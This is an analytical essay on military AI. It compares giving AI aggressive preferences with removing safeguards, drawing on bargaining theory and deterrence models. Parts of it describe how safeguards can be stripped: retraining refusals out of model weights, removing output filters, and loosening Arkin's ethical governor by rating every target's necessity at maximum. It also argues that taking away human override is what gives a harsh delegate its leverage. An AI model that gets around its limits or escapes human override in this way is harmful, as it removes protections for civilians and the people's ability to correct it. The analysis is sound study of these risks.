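# Aggressive Preferences and Removed Safeguards in Military AI

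## Two ways to make a military AI harsher

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to recognize targets, steer drones through the last stretch of an attack and propose courses of action to commanders. The more of these decisions a state hands to software, the more it matters how harsh the software is. Here, a harsher AI is one that is more willing to use force, or to use more of it, than a careful and accountable official of the same state would be. Such an AI might frighten an adversary into concessions, but it might also start a war that nobody in the government would have approved.

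A state can make its AI harsher by giving it aggressive preferences, which are goals, trained or written in, that rate harsh outcomes or the act of fighting higher than the state itself does. Or it can keep its own goals in the AI and remove some or all of the safeguards. A safeguard is any limit that rules out an action whatever its benefit, such as an order never to fire across a border. The two changes are easy to confuse because either can lead to the same attack, but the first changes how the AI values its options and the second changes which options it may choose.

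We can model a military AI as an agent that chooses, from a set P of permitted actions, the action a with the highest score v(a). Aggressive preferences change v, while removing safeguards enlarges P. Real systems, especially language models, are messier, but this simplification is good enough to distinguish the two changes.

Control theorists make the same distinction for people in organizations. Novikov's *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) uses "institutional control" for changing what subordinates may do and "motivational control" for changing what they want. Novikov calls the least a manager must spend to bar the tempting alternatives the "price of prohibition". If that price never exceeds the cost of making the desired action attractive, prohibiting works at least as well as rewarding. Novikov also includes a third method, changing the information the agent holds. A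 state could make an AI harsher by feeding it alarming intelligence, but this would give the AI false beliefs without changing its goals or limits.

*The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) describes a small experiment that changed only a robot's preferences. Two 60-centimeter humanoid robots shared an arena with two floor buttons, one of them correct. One robot stood in for a human who did not know which button was correct. The other had that information, and in every version of the experiment it compared the same five actions about once a second: do nothing, walk to either button, or point at either button. When it scored actions by how well the "human" would do, it pointed out mistakes and otherwise kept still. The experimenters then changed one line of code so that it scored actions by its own result, and it walked to the correct button whatever the other robot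 was doing. When they put a minus sign in front of the human's score, it pointed the human away from the correct button, and did nothing if the human was already heading for the wrong one.

### Where the limits sit

Limits on a military AI sit at several layers, and different people can remove each.

The innermost layer is the trained refusal, a language model's learned habit of declining certain requests. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, measured it for EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds models for soldiers. US Army veterans wrote 221 realistic questions that a model might treat as unsafe. Among 31 public models, the share of questions answered ranged from 66.7% for DeepSeek R1 to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. By contrast, no model refused more than 1.7% of the questions in *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark on military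 law. Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of questions, since the EdgeRunner team picked ones likely to trigger a refusal. But the few refusals in *ARMOR 2025* tended to concern serious matters, such as when a soldier may engage or how to handle detainees. A trained refusal is imprecise and can block a lawful question because it sounds violent. The developer can train the refusals away, and so can anyone else who has the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and knows how to retrain them.

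Software filters sit outside the model and block its inputs or outputs, and whoever runs the servers can change or remove them. FitzGerald and colleagues thought filters probably caused the blank responses they got from some models, including 12.8% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's responses to the veterans' questions. They counted blanks separately because filters are much easier to change or remove than trained behavior.

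Usage policies are the vendor's terms on what customers may do with the product. Only the vendor can waive them, but a large customer can make it expensive to keep them. In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products, according to *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring. According to the summary in Small Wars Journal (2026), the condition for ending contracts is narrower, a "repeated pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policy, and waivers of up to a year are allowed. Contracts for "any lawful use" remove the vendor's usage policies altogether.

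Rules of engagement are a military's orders on when, where and against whom its forces may use force. Commanders and their political superiors write these rules and can loosen them from one mission to the next, but they cannot lawfully permit anything the law of war prohibits.

The outermost layer is human approval, which a military may require even for a weapon that can operate without it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the defense company Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out an entire attack by themselves. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to make the final decision on each target. This requirement is part of both the system's design and its operating procedure, so the military may need the manufacturer's help to remove it.

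Directive 3000.09 is the governing policy for American weapons. Its central requirement, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Nobody has formally defined "appropriate", and American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level depends on the setting. The directive requires a senior review of certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive that review for urgent military need, but a US law reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires the secretary to notify the congressional defense committees of any waiver. The White House's *National Security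 Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the same June order, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive.

Because the layers overlap, removing one may change very little. If a planning assistant loses its refusals but an attentive officer still reviews every proposal, the assistant can suggest more without being able to do more. The outcome then depends entirely on how attentive the officer is.

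### Arkin's ethical governor

One early design kept a weapon's goals and its limits in separate parts of the program. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and his colleagues developed it in the late 2000s and called it an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. The US Army Research Office funded the work, and the prototype flew only in simulation.

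The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out. When a proposal arrives, the governor collects the relevant facts as logical statements: the target is identified, it is inside the assigned zone, it is close to a cultural landmark. It checks these against a list of prohibitions drawn from the law of war and the rules of engagement, and a single match blocks the attack. If nothing matches, it looks for a rule that requires an attack, and without one the weapon does not fire. If it finds one, it then searches through weapons and release points for the combination that does the least damage.

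For the demonstrations, Arkin's team gave the proposing software about the crudest goal possible, to attack every enemy it identified. When the simulated drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery and moved to attack, the governor blocked it because cemeteries counted as cultural property. The drone later found a convoy between a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor allowed an attack from a release point that spared both buildings but might kill anyone in the taxi. Working limits thus kept the aggressive goal from producing an atrocity, but the drone still attacked whenever the rules allowed it.

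The design also shows how such limits can be removed. Each rule has a flag marking it active or inactive, and the governor skips the inactive ones. Changing the rules that encode the law of war requires two people's permission. But a commander can also loosen the limit on collateral damage without deactivating any rule, by rating every target's military necessity 5 on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The governor tolerates no collateral damage at 1 but allows even a high level at 5.

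### One border crisis, four AIs

Suppose a neighboring state seizes a small border post. The AI has three options: hold, carry out a limited strike on the troops at the post, or strike a city. The AI's own state scores these at −2, −5 and −45 (invented numbers), counting everything it cares about, including civilian deaths and the danger of a wider war. A standing limit rules out the strike on a city.

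The aggressive version of the AI adds a bonus for hurting the enemy, 5 points for the limited strike and 50 for the city. Its scores are therefore −2, 0 and +5.

In a worse crisis, the neighbor's army has broken through and is advancing on the capital. The state's scores are −100 for holding, −70 for a limited strike and −60 for striking a city. The last score is based on an estimate that the shock of the strike would halt the advance. With the same bonuses, the aggressive scores are −100, −65 and −10.

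| AI | Border post seized | Advance on the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Hold | Limited strike |
| Aggressive preferences only | Limited strike | Limited strike |
| Limits removed only | Hold | Strike on a city |
| Both changes | Strike on a city | Strike on a city |

In the small crisis, removing the limit on striking cities makes no difference by itself, because an AI with the state's own goals has no reason to strike one. Aggressive preferences do make a difference, turning a lost outpost into an exchange of fire. In the large crisis, the aggressive AI acts the same as the unchanged one as long as its limit is intact, but an AI with the state's own goals and no limit destroys a city.

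That choice rests on a ten-point difference between the estimates for two disasters. A cautious official would want to know where the −60 came from, but would refuse the order regardless, because deliberately attacking a civilian population is a war crime. Limits exist partly to protect the state from mistakes in its own estimates. Making both changes is worse than making either one alone, because only the version with both strikes a city over a border post.

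### Deterrence, threats and commitment

The usual reason a state would want a harsher military AI is deterrence, which means discouraging an adversary from doing something by threatening to harm it in response. But carrying out a threat usually hurts the state that made it too, and the threat is credible only if the adversary believes that whoever must carry it out would still choose to.

Suppose the state announces that it will answer any seizure of a border post with a limited strike. Once the post is gone, striking scores −5 and holding −2 for the unchanged AI, so it will hold, and the neighbor can work out that the announcement is a bluff. For the aggressive AI, striking scores 0 and holding −2, so the threat becomes credible if that AI has the decision. The AI then acts as a commitment device, an arrangement that makes a state do later what it would otherwise back out of. Removing the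 limit would not make this threat credible, because an AI with the state's goals holds with or without the limit. Removing the limit would, however, make it credible to threaten a strike on a city if the neighbor marches on the capital, which the unchanged AI cannot carry out.

All of this depends on the neighbor knowing how the AI works and believing that nobody will override it. If the neighbor doesn't know, or takes the post anyway, the aggressive AI strikes, and the state ends up three points worse off than if it had let the post go.

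### Is a limit just a preference with an infinite penalty?

A natural objection is that there is only one way to make an AI harsher, because a limit can be rewritten as a preference. The limit on striking cities, for example, can be written as a score that equals v(a) for every permitted action and minus infinity for every forbidden one. An agent that maximizes this score over all actions chooses exactly what the old agent chose from the permitted set. On this view, removing the limit is another change of preferences.

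The algebra is right, and engineers use it. Novikov lists penalties among the standard ways of handling constraints shared by several agents. But the two changes differ even in the objector's notation. Removing the penalty raises the score of striking a city from minus infinity to −45, the value the state itself assigns to it. Aggressive preferences raise the score to +5, which is above the state's own valuation.

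They also trade off harms differently. The aggressive AI's bonus is finite, so enough harm can outweigh it. If the state stood to lose more than 7 points from the limited strike, rather than 5, this AI too would hold. No amount of harm can outweigh a limit. A finite penalty of 20 in place of the limit would act only as a strong preference, which the AI would override if the alternatives became bad enough. In the advance on the capital, the AI at first chooses the limited strike, at −70, over striking the city, at −80 with the penalty included. If the prospects of the limited strike worsen to −90, the AI strikes the city.

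If an infinite penalty applies to an outcome, such as the destruction of a city, every action with even a one-in-a-billion chance of causing that outcome scores minus infinity. In a border crisis that includes holding, so the AI can no longer rank its options. Actual limits avoid this problem by applying to the agent's own acts. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the company's statement of how its AI model Claude should behave, has a short list of "hard constraints" that work this way. They rule out actions rather than being weighed against other considerations, and Claude can always satisfy all of them at once by refusing. They also aren't goals for Claude to promote, so it may not undermine human oversight of AI even to stop someone else's attack with biological weapons. Anthropic calls this result unattractive but accepts it for the sake of predictability. An objector could apply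 the infinite penalty to the AI's own acts instead, but it would then be equivalent to a hard constraint.

The difference matters most once a threat has failed. After the neighbor has taken the post, a strike can no longer deter the seizure. The AI without limits considers the state's current interests and does not strike. The aggressive AI strikes because it has always placed some value on hurting the enemy.

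The two changes need different repairs. Restoring the limit on an AI with both changes stops it from striking cities, but it still opens fire over a border post. Correcting its goals without restoring the limit stops it from opening fire over the border post, but it still strikes a city when the capital is in danger. Restoring a limit can be as simple as issuing an order or switching a filter back on, and people can check the result. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* says that bright-line rules make a model's actions more predictable, transparent and testable, but concedes that rules can be applied badly in unforeseen situations. Goals are usually harder to inspect and restore. The robot with the minus sign was an exception because its values were in one readable line of code.

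The objection still mostly applies to trained refusals. Training produces a language model's refusals and whatever serves as its goals in the same set of weights, with no separate mechanism between them to restrain the model. It takes experiments to determine whether someone can remove the refusals without affecting the goals.

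## What aggressive preferences buy in bargaining theory

People used harsh agents to make threats credible long before anyone could write goals into software. *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, mentions extortionists who send "thugs and sadists" to collect their money (Schelling, 1980). An extortionist may gain nothing by hurting a victim who has already refused to pay, but the victim knows that a sadist will hurt him anyway. Governments use a similar tactic when they conspicuously hand authority to a commander whose motives everyone knows. Schelling saw the same logic in a proposal of the time to give European governments nuclear weapons, since in some crises they might look less hesitant than the United States.

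A small game in the book, told as a story about a challenger and a defender, illustrates the idea with numbers. The challenger first yields or presses, and the defender then stands firm or gives way. If the challenger yields, the defender stands firm and gets 5. If the challenger presses, the defender gets 0 by standing firm and 1 by giving way, so it gives way. The challenger foresees this and presses, getting 5 and leaving the defender with 1. But if the defender irreversibly hands its move to a third party who always gets one point more by standing firm than by giving way, the challenger would get only 2 from pressing and 3 from yielding, so it yields. The defender then gets 5, or 3 if it has to pay the third party out of its own winnings.

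The third party is a delegate, an agent that makes a decision on someone else's behalf, and an AI with aggressive preferences could play the same role. Schelling describes such moves in general as a player reducing some of its own payoffs "visibly and irreversibly", and both conditions are hard to meet with an AI.

### Splitting a prize in the shadow of war

How much a harsh delegate is worth depends on what the two sides could agree on instead of fighting. The standard model comes from Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). States A and B dispute a prize worth 1, such as land, that they can divide at any point. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p. War costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB, both in units of the prize. Fighting is therefore worth p − cA to A, so A prefers any larger share to war. It is worth 1 − p − cB to B, so B prefers any deal that leaves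 A less than p + cB. The settlement range is the set of deals that both sides prefer to fighting, which are those that give A a share between p − cA and p + cB.

Fearon illustrates the bargaining range with $100. Each side can pay $20 to fight for an even chance at the whole sum, so fighting is worth $30 to each, and both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. The range exists because war destroys value that the two sides could share by avoiding it. The result requires a divisible prize and leaders who don't like gambling for its own sake. It also requires that fighting itself be a loss to each side. Fearon therefore sets aside states that "enjoy the activity of fighting for its own sake", and an AI with strong enough aggressive preferences falls within that exception.

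The model doesn't determine which deal in the range the two sides will reach. A simple assumption is that they settle at the midpoint. With p = 0.5 and both costs at 0.2, the range runs from 0.30 to 0.70, and A gets 0.50.

Suppose A now gives an AI the power to negotiate and to decide on war, and the AI feels a cost d where A would feel cA. It rejects any share below p − d, so the middle of the new range gives A

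p + (cB − d)/2,

and a deal exists only if d + cB is at least 0.

| Cost the AI feels (d) | Settlement range | What A gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (A's own cost, or no delegate) | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.60 |
| −0.1 | 0.60 to 0.70 | 0.65 |
| −0.2 | 0.70 only | 0.70 |
| Below −0.2 | None | War, worth 0.30 |

A's extra share comes from bargaining leverage and is taken entirely from B, since the AI creates no new value. If the AI causes a war, 0.4 of the prize's value is lost. A gains 0.05 for every 0.1 by which it lowers the felt cost, up to a maximum payoff of 0.70. If the AI is even slightly harsher than this best setting, A's payoff drops to 0.30.

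An AI might also have a lower d because it wants the land more than its state does. Fearon measures the costs of war relative to the value of what is at stake, so if the AI values the land twice as highly, d falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and A gets 0.55. However much the AI wants the land, d stays above zero and a settlement range remains. Only a taste for fighting, or for hurting the enemy, can push d below zero. If both sides know all the numbers, war follows only when that taste outweighs the two states' combined costs of war.

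The gain from a harsh delegate also depends on the even split. If B can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it will offer A the bottom of the range, which is 0.30 without a delegate, 0.50 at d = 0 and 0.60 at d = −0.1. If A makes the offer, it gets 0.70 in all three cases, so the delegate doesn't help. A harsh delegate therefore helps most when a state is otherwise bad at bargaining.

A state rarely knows its adversary's costs exactly. Suppose B's cost is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.1, and A must build its AI before finding out which. At d = −0.1, the two states reach a deal either way and A averages 0.625. At d = −0.2, A gets 0.70 if B's cost is 0.2 but fights if it is 0.1, and its average falls to 0.50.

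If state A negotiates for itself and always settles, it gets 0.50. An AI with d = −0.1 gets A 0.65 when talks succeed and 0.30 when they fail, so A does better with the AI unless talks fail in more than about 43% of crises. That threshold is surprisingly high, and it depends on war doing little damage relative to the prize. If war did each side damage worth ten times the prize, A would do worse with the AI once the chance of war exceeded about 5%, even if the AI won the entire prize in every deal. The case for aggressive preferences is therefore much stronger in a skirmish over fishing grounds than in a crisis between nuclear powers.

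### When both sides do it

B can also build a harsh AI. Against an AI with a felt cost of zero, B gets only 0.40 of the prize. If B also delegates to an AI with zero felt cost, each state gets 0.50 again. Neither state has gained anything, but the settlement range has shrunk from a width of 0.4 to a single point.

With a wider range of acceptable deals, the two sides can avoid war even when they misjudge their chances of winning. Fearon discusses what happens when they disagree about who would win. In the $100 example, if each is certain of victory, each demands at least $80 and no deal is possible. More generally, a deal exists only if the gap between the two sides' estimates of A's chances is no larger than the sum of their felt costs. Two governments with felt costs of 0.2 each can both be fairly overconfident and still find a deal, for example if A puts its chances at 69% and B puts A's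 chances at 31%. Two AIs that feel no cost go to war if A puts its chances at 51% and B puts A's chances at 50%.

Fearon adds that rational states should realize that only one probability of winning can be right, so the puzzle is why they don't share what they know. He answers that each state knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and each has a reason to exaggerate. We should therefore expect disagreements of a few percentage points, and between two AIs that assign no cost to fighting, even disagreements that small can rule out a peaceful settlement.

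In this model, the two states use up the whole bargaining range. Whatever felt cost B's AI has, A does best to make its own AI just harsh enough to leave a single possible deal, and the same is true of B, so their felt costs end up adding to zero. If A moves first and commits to −0.1, for example, B's best reply is an AI that feels a cost of 0.1, and A gets 0.60. The states can also end up in a worse equilibrium, where both AIs have felt costs below −0.2 and they fight. Neither state can do better by softening only its own AI, because any deal the other side's AI would accept would give that state less than the 0.30 it expects from war.

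Delegates could also carry instructions to cooperate if the opponent's delegate cooperates. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes an agent with irreversible instructions as a commitment device and cites results in which playing through such agents allows many outcomes that one-off play would rule out. But an instruction to cooperate, like a threat, has to be visible and permanent.

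### Countries that choose biased leaders

Models of political leaders also show an incentive to choose harsh delegates. *Political Bias and War* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) defines a leader's bias as the leader's share of the gains from a war divided by the leader's share of what the country puts at risk. A leader with a bias of 1 weighs war as the country would. A general who gains personal power from victory has a bias above 1, and a politician who fears losing office after a defeat may have one below 1. An AI that valued captured wealth at three times its worth to the state, but counted losses correctly, would have a bias of 3.

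If both leaders are unbiased, one can always pay the other not to fight, provided that whoever takes the payment can commit to keeping the peace. With enough bias on one or both sides, no payment prevents war. This can happen even if neither leader enjoys fighting, because a biased leader gives more weight to winnings than to losses.

In the main example, two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. War costs each country a tenth of its wealth, and the winner takes 40% of the loser's. For an unbiased country, the expected gains and losses from conquest cancel out, leaving only the cost of war, so it will pay up to 10 to avoid one. A leader with bias b sees an expected gain of 20b against an expected loss of 30, and attacks if b is above 1.5.

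When a leader with a bias of 3 meets an unbiased one, the unbiased country gives up exactly 10 and there is no war. Two leaders with a bias of 3 always fight, and each country loses 10 on average. This is the hawk-dove game, in which playing hawk is the better choice only if the other side plays dove.

A leader biased toward war helps a country by extracting concessions. Where no payments are possible, Jackson and Morelli find that citizens always do best with an unbiased leader, since the only thing left to decide is whether to fight. They conclude that payments and enforceable treaties may indirectly cause wars by giving countries a reason to choose biased leaders. *Bargaining with a biased autocrat* extends their model to a leader who stays in power for a long time. In this version, a country that can select its leader always selects one biased toward war, and war sometimes comes only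 after a long delay. Years of successful bargaining therefore wouldn't prove that a harsh delegate was safe.

Jackson and Morelli also consider uncertain stakes, where a country picks its leader without knowing whether the winner of a war would take 40% or 60% of the loser's wealth. A leader with a bias of 2 always gets a deal, worth 5 at the lower stakes and 10 at the higher. A leader with a bias of 3 gets 10 at the lower stakes but goes to war at the higher, because the demand exceeds what the other country will pay. On these numbers, the country does better with the more biased leader whenever the chance of the lower stakes is above 80%, so it knowingly accepts a risk of war of up to one in five.

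The analysis of these payments assumes that the aggressor keeps its promise not to attack. Jackson and Morelli also give an example in which it can't commit to peace. A leader with a bias of 4 demands payment from an unbiased country of equal wealth. A payment of 10 raises the aggressor's chance of winning from one half to three quarters, and it attacks anyway, but paying only 8 keeps the peace because it barely changes the odds. The inability to commit is a particular problem for an AI that likes fighting, since it will still like fighting after it has been paid, and an adversary that understands this has less reason to concede anything.

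### Lessons from firms

Economists have worked out the same idea in detail for companies, where the owner is the principal and the manager is the delegate. John Vickers set out an early version in 1985. In *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2011), the manager maximizes the firm's profit plus a bonus for every unit sold. The bonus leads the manager to sell more than would maximize profit, much as an aggressive AI fights more than its state would.

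Suppose two firms sell the same product, and the profit on each unit is 12 minus their combined output. If both maximize profit, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If one owner publicly gives its manager a bonus of 3 per unit, that manager makes 6 units. The rival cuts its output to 3 to limit the fall in price, and the profits are 18 and 9. If both owners can offer bonuses, each chooses 2.4 per unit, and each firm makes 4.8 units and earns 11.52. Both firms are worse off than if neither had used a bonus, even though each owner chose the best bonus given the other's choice.

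Lekeas and Stamatopoulos find that when firms choose their output one after another, every firm except the first mover uses a bonus, and the later a firm moves, the larger its bonus. Rivals who choose earlier expect an aggressive manager to produce a lot whatever they do, so they produce less themselves. The first mover has no earlier rival to influence. Schelling's defender, who moves second, benefits for the same reason as the later firms.

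The most important result for war is that aggression can be the wrong choice. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, found that owners push managers to overproduce when firms compete on quantity. When firms with distinct products compete on price, owners instead want managers to be less aggressive than they would be if they cared only about profit. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, found the same reversal, with price competitors behaving almost as if they were colluding. The results differ because of how rivals react. A firm usually cuts its output when a competitor expands, so looking aggressive is an advantage. But it usually cuts its prices when a competitor does, so an owner prefers a manager who keeps prices high and makes it easier for the rival to do the same.

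An adversary that faces a harsher AI may give up territory, as in the model of the divided prize. But it may also put its forces on alert, build a harsher AI of its own, or strike first. If the adversary is likely to respond harshly, a state would do better with an AI milder than itself. Fearon's model with a delegate added can't show this for a single AI, because B can only bargain in that model. The theory therefore supports aggressive preferences only when a state has good reason to think its adversary will back down.

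Fershtman and Judd also found that owners depart less from profit maximization when the firms' costs are uncertain. That fits the calculation in which a state unsure of B's costs did better with the less extreme AI.

### Delegates that nobody can see

Most of these results assume that the adversary can see what the delegate wants. In *Game-Playing Agents*, Katz (1991) concluded that, in a basic case, a secret contract could not serve as a commitment.

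The border post from the earlier example shows why. An AI with the state's own goals would let the neighbor take the post. Suppose the state announces that it has added a bonus that makes the AI strike, but the neighbor can't check. The bonus has no effect if the neighbor believes the announcement and stays away, and it leaves the state worse off if the neighbor takes the post anyway. Leaving the bonus out therefore never hurts the state, and a neighbor who understands this will ignore the announcement and take the post.

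Katz's basic case requires everyone to know that the principal and the agent have the same preferences over income and effort, and that some contract would solve the ordinary problems between them. When these conditions fail, as he thought they typically would, contract terms the two agreed on for ordinary reasons can commit the agent as a side effect. Similarly, if a state trained its AI mainly to win simulated battles because that was the easiest way to train it, an adversary who knew how such systems are made might expect it to be harsh without inspecting it.

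Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, reply that an adversary may learn something just from seeing that its opponent has hired an agent. In their example, a proposer has $6 to split and can offer the responder either $1 (the low offer) or $5 (the high offer), keeping the rest. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who plays in person will accept $1, so the proposer offers $1.

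Now the responder can pay for an agent, whose contract may reward it for refusing the low offer or for accepting any offer. The proposer sees the agent but not the contract. Since the responder could accept $1 in person for free, the proposer concludes that the agent was hired to refuse the low offer, and makes the high one. This reasoning is fragile, because the low offer is still the better choice if the proposer thinks there is more than a one-in-five chance that the agent would accept it. Koçkesen and Ok consider that belief implausible because hiring an agent takes money and thought, so people don't do it by accident.

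This argument is weaker for military AI. It works because the responder in the example has no reason to hire an agent except to look tough. A state has many other reasons to use AI, including speed, a shortage of trained operators and enemy jamming of its radio links. An adversary that sees an autonomous system in the field therefore learns little about the system's preferences.

Theorists disagree about how much a commitment is worth when the rival sees it imperfectly. According to Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, Kyle Bagwell argued in 1994 that even a little noise in what the rival sees can destroy the value of committing first. Chaim Fershtman and Ehud Kalai replied in 1997 that delegation keeps some value if there is a chance that the rival sees the contract accurately.

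### Inspecting the AI and overriding it

Schelling held that a commitment has to come with evidence. A person can say over the telephone that a gun is loaded, but has to show the gun to prove it. Schelling also pointed out that the secret ballot protects voters by making evidence impossible. A voter who can't prove how he voted can't sell his vote, and nobody gains by threatening him over it. Military secrecy similarly prevents a state from proving what its AI values, so the state can't use those values to threaten anyone.

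B has good reason to doubt A's claim that its AI is harsh. A does best when its AI shares A's goals but B wrongly believes the AI is harsh, because A then gets 0.65 of the prize and never fights a war it doesn't want. Every state would claim to have a harsh AI whether or not it did, so the claim alone gives B no reason to believe it.

Looking inside the system would be better evidence, but few systems are as easy to read as the robot with its values in one line of code. With a language model, a state could let its adversary run experiments on a copy. The adversary would then need proof that the copy matched the system in the field and that nobody would retrain that system later. The state would also show its adversary how its weapon makes decisions, including where it makes mistakes.

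The AI's record in earlier crises is easier to observe, but it shows only what the AI did in the situations that came up. Katz had a similar doubt about companies that disclose what they pay their managers, because the commitment depends on the rule that determines the pay, and the figures show only the amounts. An AI's threat depends on what it would do in a crisis that hasn't happened yet, and an adversary may have to provoke that crisis to find out.

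In *Game Manipulators*, Ramírez, Kolumbus and colleagues (2023) simulated players that learned by repeating whatever had paid off in games altered by binding offers. The players avoided choices that were always bad, but they didn't always reach the outcome that reasoning ahead would have produced. In those cases, the side that made the offer would probably have done better to make none. An adversary that relies on its own AI, trained by trial and error, could likewise fail to respond to a real, visible threat.

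Even an adversary that knows exactly what the AI wants must still consider whether the AI will make the final decision. *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2009) studies contracts that a principal and its delegate can rewrite after the game has begun. If a threat fails, the delegate is supposed to do something that hurts its principal. Both would then gain by dropping the contract, and the adversary can foresee this, so a contract they can renegotiate without friction has no effect.

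A commitment can sometimes survive renegotiation if the other party to the contract can't see the offer. Suppose a responder has agreed to pay an outsider more if it accepts an offer than if it refuses. The outsider sees only whether the responder accepts, so the extra payment is the same for low and high offers. It is big enough to cancel the gain from accepting a low offer, but not a high one. When the responder asks for new terms, the outsider can't tell whether a low offer really arrived or the responder merely wants to pay less, and so refuses. The commitment then holds in one of the two small games that Gerratana and Koçkesen analyze, but fails in the other.

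A state can retrain its own AI, cancel its orders or switch it off without anyone's consent, so the AI is a weaker commitment than a contract with an outsider. Requiring a human to approve each attack weakens the commitment further, because the approving officer's job is to refuse attacks that a careful person would refuse. In the model, this returns A to a felt cost of 0.2 and a share of 0.50. The state gets leverage from aggressive preferences only if it gives up some of its power to override them, for instance by letting the AI act faster than officials can respond or operate without a radio link. The same arrangement prevents officials from stopping the AI when it has misread a radar image or when the other side is already backing down.

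Schelling tells a story about striking Japanese railway workers who sat down on the tracks. The engineer of an approaching train is in a weak position as long as he is driving, since everyone knows he can stop. Schelling suggests that he set the throttle to a slow speed, climb down where the strikers can see him, walk through the station and get back on as the train catches up with him. The strikers can defeat this by locking themselves to the tracks and throwing away the key, but only if they tell the engineer before he leaves the cab, because after that nobody is on board to stop the train.

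## What removing safeguards buys in bargaining theory

A state can also gain leverage by letting its AI do things that used to be off limits, without changing the AI's goals. Suppose a standing limit keeps state A's AI from attacking bridges and power stations that civilians use. Lifting it could change three numbers in Fearon's model, in which two states, A and B, divide a prize. A's chance of winning may rise, because B's army needs the bridges and the electricity. B's cost of war may rise, because the attacks do more damage. A's own cost may rise too, because some of the attacks would break the law of war, anger allies or hurt A's reputation. When Russia stepped up its bombing of Ukrainian civilians in the summer of 2025, a commentary in The Moscow Times (2025) argued that Putin was endangering the goodwill he had built up in Washington.

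In the starting example, each state has an even chance of winning, war costs each of them 0.2 of the prize, and A gets 0.50 at the midpoint of the settlement range. Suppose that using the new option raises A's chance of winning to 0.55, B's cost to 0.30 and A's cost to 0.22. War is then worth 0.55 − 0.22 = 0.33 to A, more than the 0.30 A could expect with the limit in place, so A would use the option in a war. B now prefers any deal that leaves A less than 0.55 + 0.30 = 0.85 to war. The settlement range runs from 0.33 to 0.85, and A gets the midpoint, 0.59. A's gain of 0.09 is the sum of 0.05 from its better odds and 0.05 from B's higher cost, minus 0.01 from its own higher cost.

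If the option instead raises A's cost to 0.30, a war in which A uses it is worth only 0.25 to A. A would rather fight within the old limit, and B can work this out. A's threat to use the option is therefore not credible, and A's share stays at 0.50, even though the option would hurt B just as much as before.

In general, A would use an option only if it adds more to A's chance of winning than to A's cost, regardless of the damage to B. In this model, an option that hurts B without improving A's odds is never worth using if it costs A anything. The leverage also disappears abruptly. A gets about 0.575 if the option raises its cost to just under 0.25, but is back at 0.50 if the cost rises to just over 0.25.

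Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, drew the same line between two sorts of threat. A state that threatens to fight if attacked is only telling its adversary what it would want to do anyway. A state that threatens massive retaliation for a small encroachment would have no reason to carry out the threat before or after the encroachment. Lifting a limit creates new threats of the first sort only. To make the second sort credible, the state has to change its incentives or appear to. Schelling lists faking a desire for revenge as one way to do this, but he thought it was "probably most readily available to the truly revengeful", a description that would fit an AI with aggressive preferences.

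### Adding an AI that feels no cost

Now suppose A hands the decision to an AI that counts none of the costs of war, including those that come through law, allies and reputation. With the limit in place, A gets 0.60, as before. With the limit lifted, the AI values war at 0.55 and will use the option even if the state's true cost is 0.30. The bargaining range runs from 0.55 to 0.85, and A gets 0.70.

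| Who decides | Limit kept | Limit lifted (using the option raises A's cost to 0.30) |
|---|---|---|
| A itself | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| An AI that feels no cost | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Lifting the limit alone gains nothing and the AI's preferences alone gain 0.10, but together they gain 0.20. The threat was empty because A was unwilling to bear the extra cost, but the AI ignores that cost, which makes the threat credible. If the option raised A's cost only to 0.22, lifting the limit alone would gain 0.09 and the AI's preferences alone would still gain 0.10. The joint gain would still be 0.20, only 0.01 more than the sum of the separate gains. The two changes reinforce each other most when the limit covers something the state would regret doing, which is also when a cautious official would most want a limit.

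If talks fail, the AI with both changes uses the option, which leaves A with 0.25. In the other three cases, war is worth 0.30 to A.

Lifting the limit also makes it more tempting to build an even harsher AI. The harshest AI that still leaves a deal possible gets A 0.70 with the limit in place, but could get A 0.85 without it.

### More room for a deal, and a worse war

An AI that gives no weight to the costs of war narrows the settlement range. Removing a limit that A would want to cross widens the range from 0.40 to 0.52, so the two governments can disagree more about who would win and still reach a deal. The range widens only because its width equals the combined cost of the war, and fighting without the limit would destroy more.

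If B also lifts a matching limit, the odds return to even and each state's cost of war rises to 0.32, because the enemy's new option adds 0.10 and its own adds 0.02. The bargaining range is then 0.64 wide, and each state gets 0.50 again. If war comes anyway, through an accident or a misread signal, each is left with 0.18 instead of the 0.30 it would have had with both limits in place. Yet neither would want to restore its own limit alone, because its share would drop to 0.41.

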